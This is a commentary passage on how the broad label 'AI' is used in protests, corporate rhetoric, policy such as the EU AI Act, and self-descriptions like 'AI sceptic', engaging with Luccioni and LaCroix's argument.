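"AI" can be a misleading label too. In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) argue that the term covers so many methods, products, buildings and imagined future machines that a claim about one may be false of another. Vandals who attacked Mila, an AI research institute in Montréal, wrote "BURN THE DATA CENTERS" on its walls. Placards at other protests have shown killer robots, surveillance cameras and figures for chatbots' water use.

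Companies benefit from the same vagueness. Jensen Huang of Nvidia has said that the world will use much more fossil fuel over the next few years, but that people who want a sustainable future should "lean into AI". Luccioni and LaCroix reply that the programs most useful to climate science are usually far smaller than the language models behind the boom in data centres. The benefits of the small programs can't justify the energy use of the large ones.

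They also think that protesting against AI as a single, powerful being helps the companies that want people to see it that way. They call the alarm a "moral panic", sociology's term for public outrage that far exceeds the real harm. In a moral panic, officials or newspapers usually turn people against an unpopular group, but here, they argue, company heads spread fear of their own products, which makes the products seem powerful and draws attention away from pollution and working conditions.

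Calling the fear a moral panic assumes that the danger is small, which is what the two sides disagree about. Not all the warnings come from people with something to sell, either. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers, and Coxon left Anthropic before his shares vested.

Luccioni and LaCroix go too far in claiming that policy meant to govern "AI" must fail because the word doesn't describe one kind of technology. The EU's AI Act defines AI broadly and then sets different duties for different uses. Some cases are borderline, but an employer can still find out whether its hiring software is covered.

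Their advice to name particular technologies is still good, especially for protesters. "Fuck AI" covers both a chatbot and a small program that helps doctors find breast cancer, so a company can respond by talking about medicine. That response doesn't work when residents object to pollution from gas turbines at a particular data centre, as they did at xAI's Colossus 1, because the company has to answer that complaint or move the turbines.

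### When a label helps

A broad label can help people work together without first agreeing about everything. A declaration promoted by the Future of Life Institute won support from labour unions and from Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. Its priorities included "Keeping Humans In Charge" and "Accountability for AI companies". Someone worried about layoffs could support both without fearing extinction. Vagueness makes such slogans popular, but it becomes a problem when the allies have to write a law, because one may want accountability through lawsuits and another through licences.

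People can also use a label to introduce their own views. Riley calls himself an AI sceptic and immediately explains that AI isn't fake, that it is sometimes bad and sometimes not, and that he wants to balance the influence of its promoters in education. Willison (2024) wrote in *11th December 2024* that being listed among the technical sceptics sounded right to him. Narayanan and Kapoor, however, later rejected the label "AI sceptics". A journalist who calls them sceptics should at least mention this and say which claims about AI they doubt.
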